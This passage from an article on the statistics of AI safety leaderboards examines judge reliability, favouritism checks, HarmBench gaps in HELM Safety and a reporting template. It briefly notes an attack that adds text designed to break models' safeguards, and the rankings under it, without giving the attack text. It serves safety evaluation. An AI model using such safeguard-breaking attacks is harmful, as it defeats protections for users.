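None of the other 21 gaps has an unpaired p-value below 0.05, even before correction. The two clear breaks also depend on treating the scenarios as independent. If differences between models had a correlation of just 0.05 within each behaviour, the design effect would be about 2.2 and both p-values would rise to about 0.005, above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00018. The leaderboard offers intervals that account for grouping by behaviour, which are the right ones for judging whether the ranking would hold for other behaviours.

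The ranking is based on pass rates, and ranking by average score would change the order. Grok 4.1 is eighth by pass rate (66.7%) but would be eleventh by average score (3.72).

The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, which also ranks second. Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations, and the average human score correlated with the judge's at 0.84. They chose the conversations by the judge's scores and included 30 borderline cases. People and the judge agreed on pass, borderline or fail in 70% of the conversations (Wilson interval 56% to 81%). Agreement would probably be higher on a random sample, because borderline cases are the hardest. But 50 conversations are only about two per model, too few to show whether the judge is equally accurate for every model.

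To check for favouritism, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 450 of the same conversations. Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others, and the two outside judges gave them similar leads of 0.39 and 0.35. This is good evidence against strong favouritism, but it can't settle close calls. If one in eight conversations came from a Claude model, as in the ranking, the difference between the leads given by Claude and GPT-5.2 as judges would have a margin of error of about 0.28 points, which is larger than Claude 4.5 Opus's 0.12-point lead over GPT-5.2.

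### HELM Safety

The announcement of HELM Safety by Kaiyom and colleagues gives no confidence intervals or significance tests. It also doesn't list the models' overall scores, so a reader can't check the main ranking from it. It does list nine models' scores on HarmBench, which has 321 prompts, so a reader can check the differences between those scores with an unpaired test.

HarmBench scores are averages of grades between 0 and 1. Such grades can't vary more than yes-or-no results with the same average, so treating the scores as pass rates gives p-values that are, if anything, too high.

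| Neighbouring models | Scores (published) | p-value (calculated) | Significant after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | 98.1%, 91.3% | 0.0001 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 Turbo | 91.3%, 89.8% | 0.52 | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini | 89.8%, 84.9% | 0.06 | No |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 84.9%, 82.9% | 0.49 | No |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B | 82.9%, 72.7% | 0.002 | Yes |
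| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | 72.7%, 64.0% | 0.02 | No |
| Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0%, 63.3% | 0.85 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B | 63.3%, 45.1% | below 0.00001 | Yes |

Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead, remain statistically significant after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Kaiyom and colleagues selected these nine models to show the effect of an attack, which adds text designed to break the models' safeguards. Under the attack, Sonnet stayed first, but Claude 3 Haiku fell from second to fourth and GPT-4 Turbo from third to sixth. The order between first and last place therefore applies only to prompts without the attack.

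The announcement reports how often each judge returned a usable grade, but not how often its grades matched human grades. A judge whose false-positive rate differs between models could produce a gap as large as Sonnet's 6.8-point lead over Haiku. The 53-point gap between Sonnet and Mixtral is much harder to explain that way.

### A reporting template

An evaluator can spare readers this work by including two short tables. The first describes the test and applies to every model. It is shown here for the six-model example, with 95% intervals in brackets.

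| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 100, independent, the same for all models |
| Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Judge | Name, version and full instructions |
| Validation set | 100 responses labelled by people, 20 unsafe and 80 safe |
| Judge's errors | Sensitivity 90% (70–97%), false-positive rate 5% (2–12%), assumed equal for all models |
| Test | McNemar's exact test with Holm's correction for 15 pairs |
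| Scoring | Every prompt counts equally; seven alternative scorings also tried |

The second table has one row per model. This is the row for D:

| Model | Unsafe responses | Unsafe rate | Corrected for judge error | Rank interval | Ranks across all eight scorings | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 14 of 100 | 14% (8.5–22.1%) | 10.6% (0.9–22.1%) | 1–5 | 3–4 | Safer than F |

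The evaluator should also publish a file with the label each model received on each prompt, so that readers can run paired tests. The file can identify prompts by number alone. Contreras kept most of Aymara's prompts private so that developers couldn't train models on them, and a file like this wouldn't have revealed the prompts.
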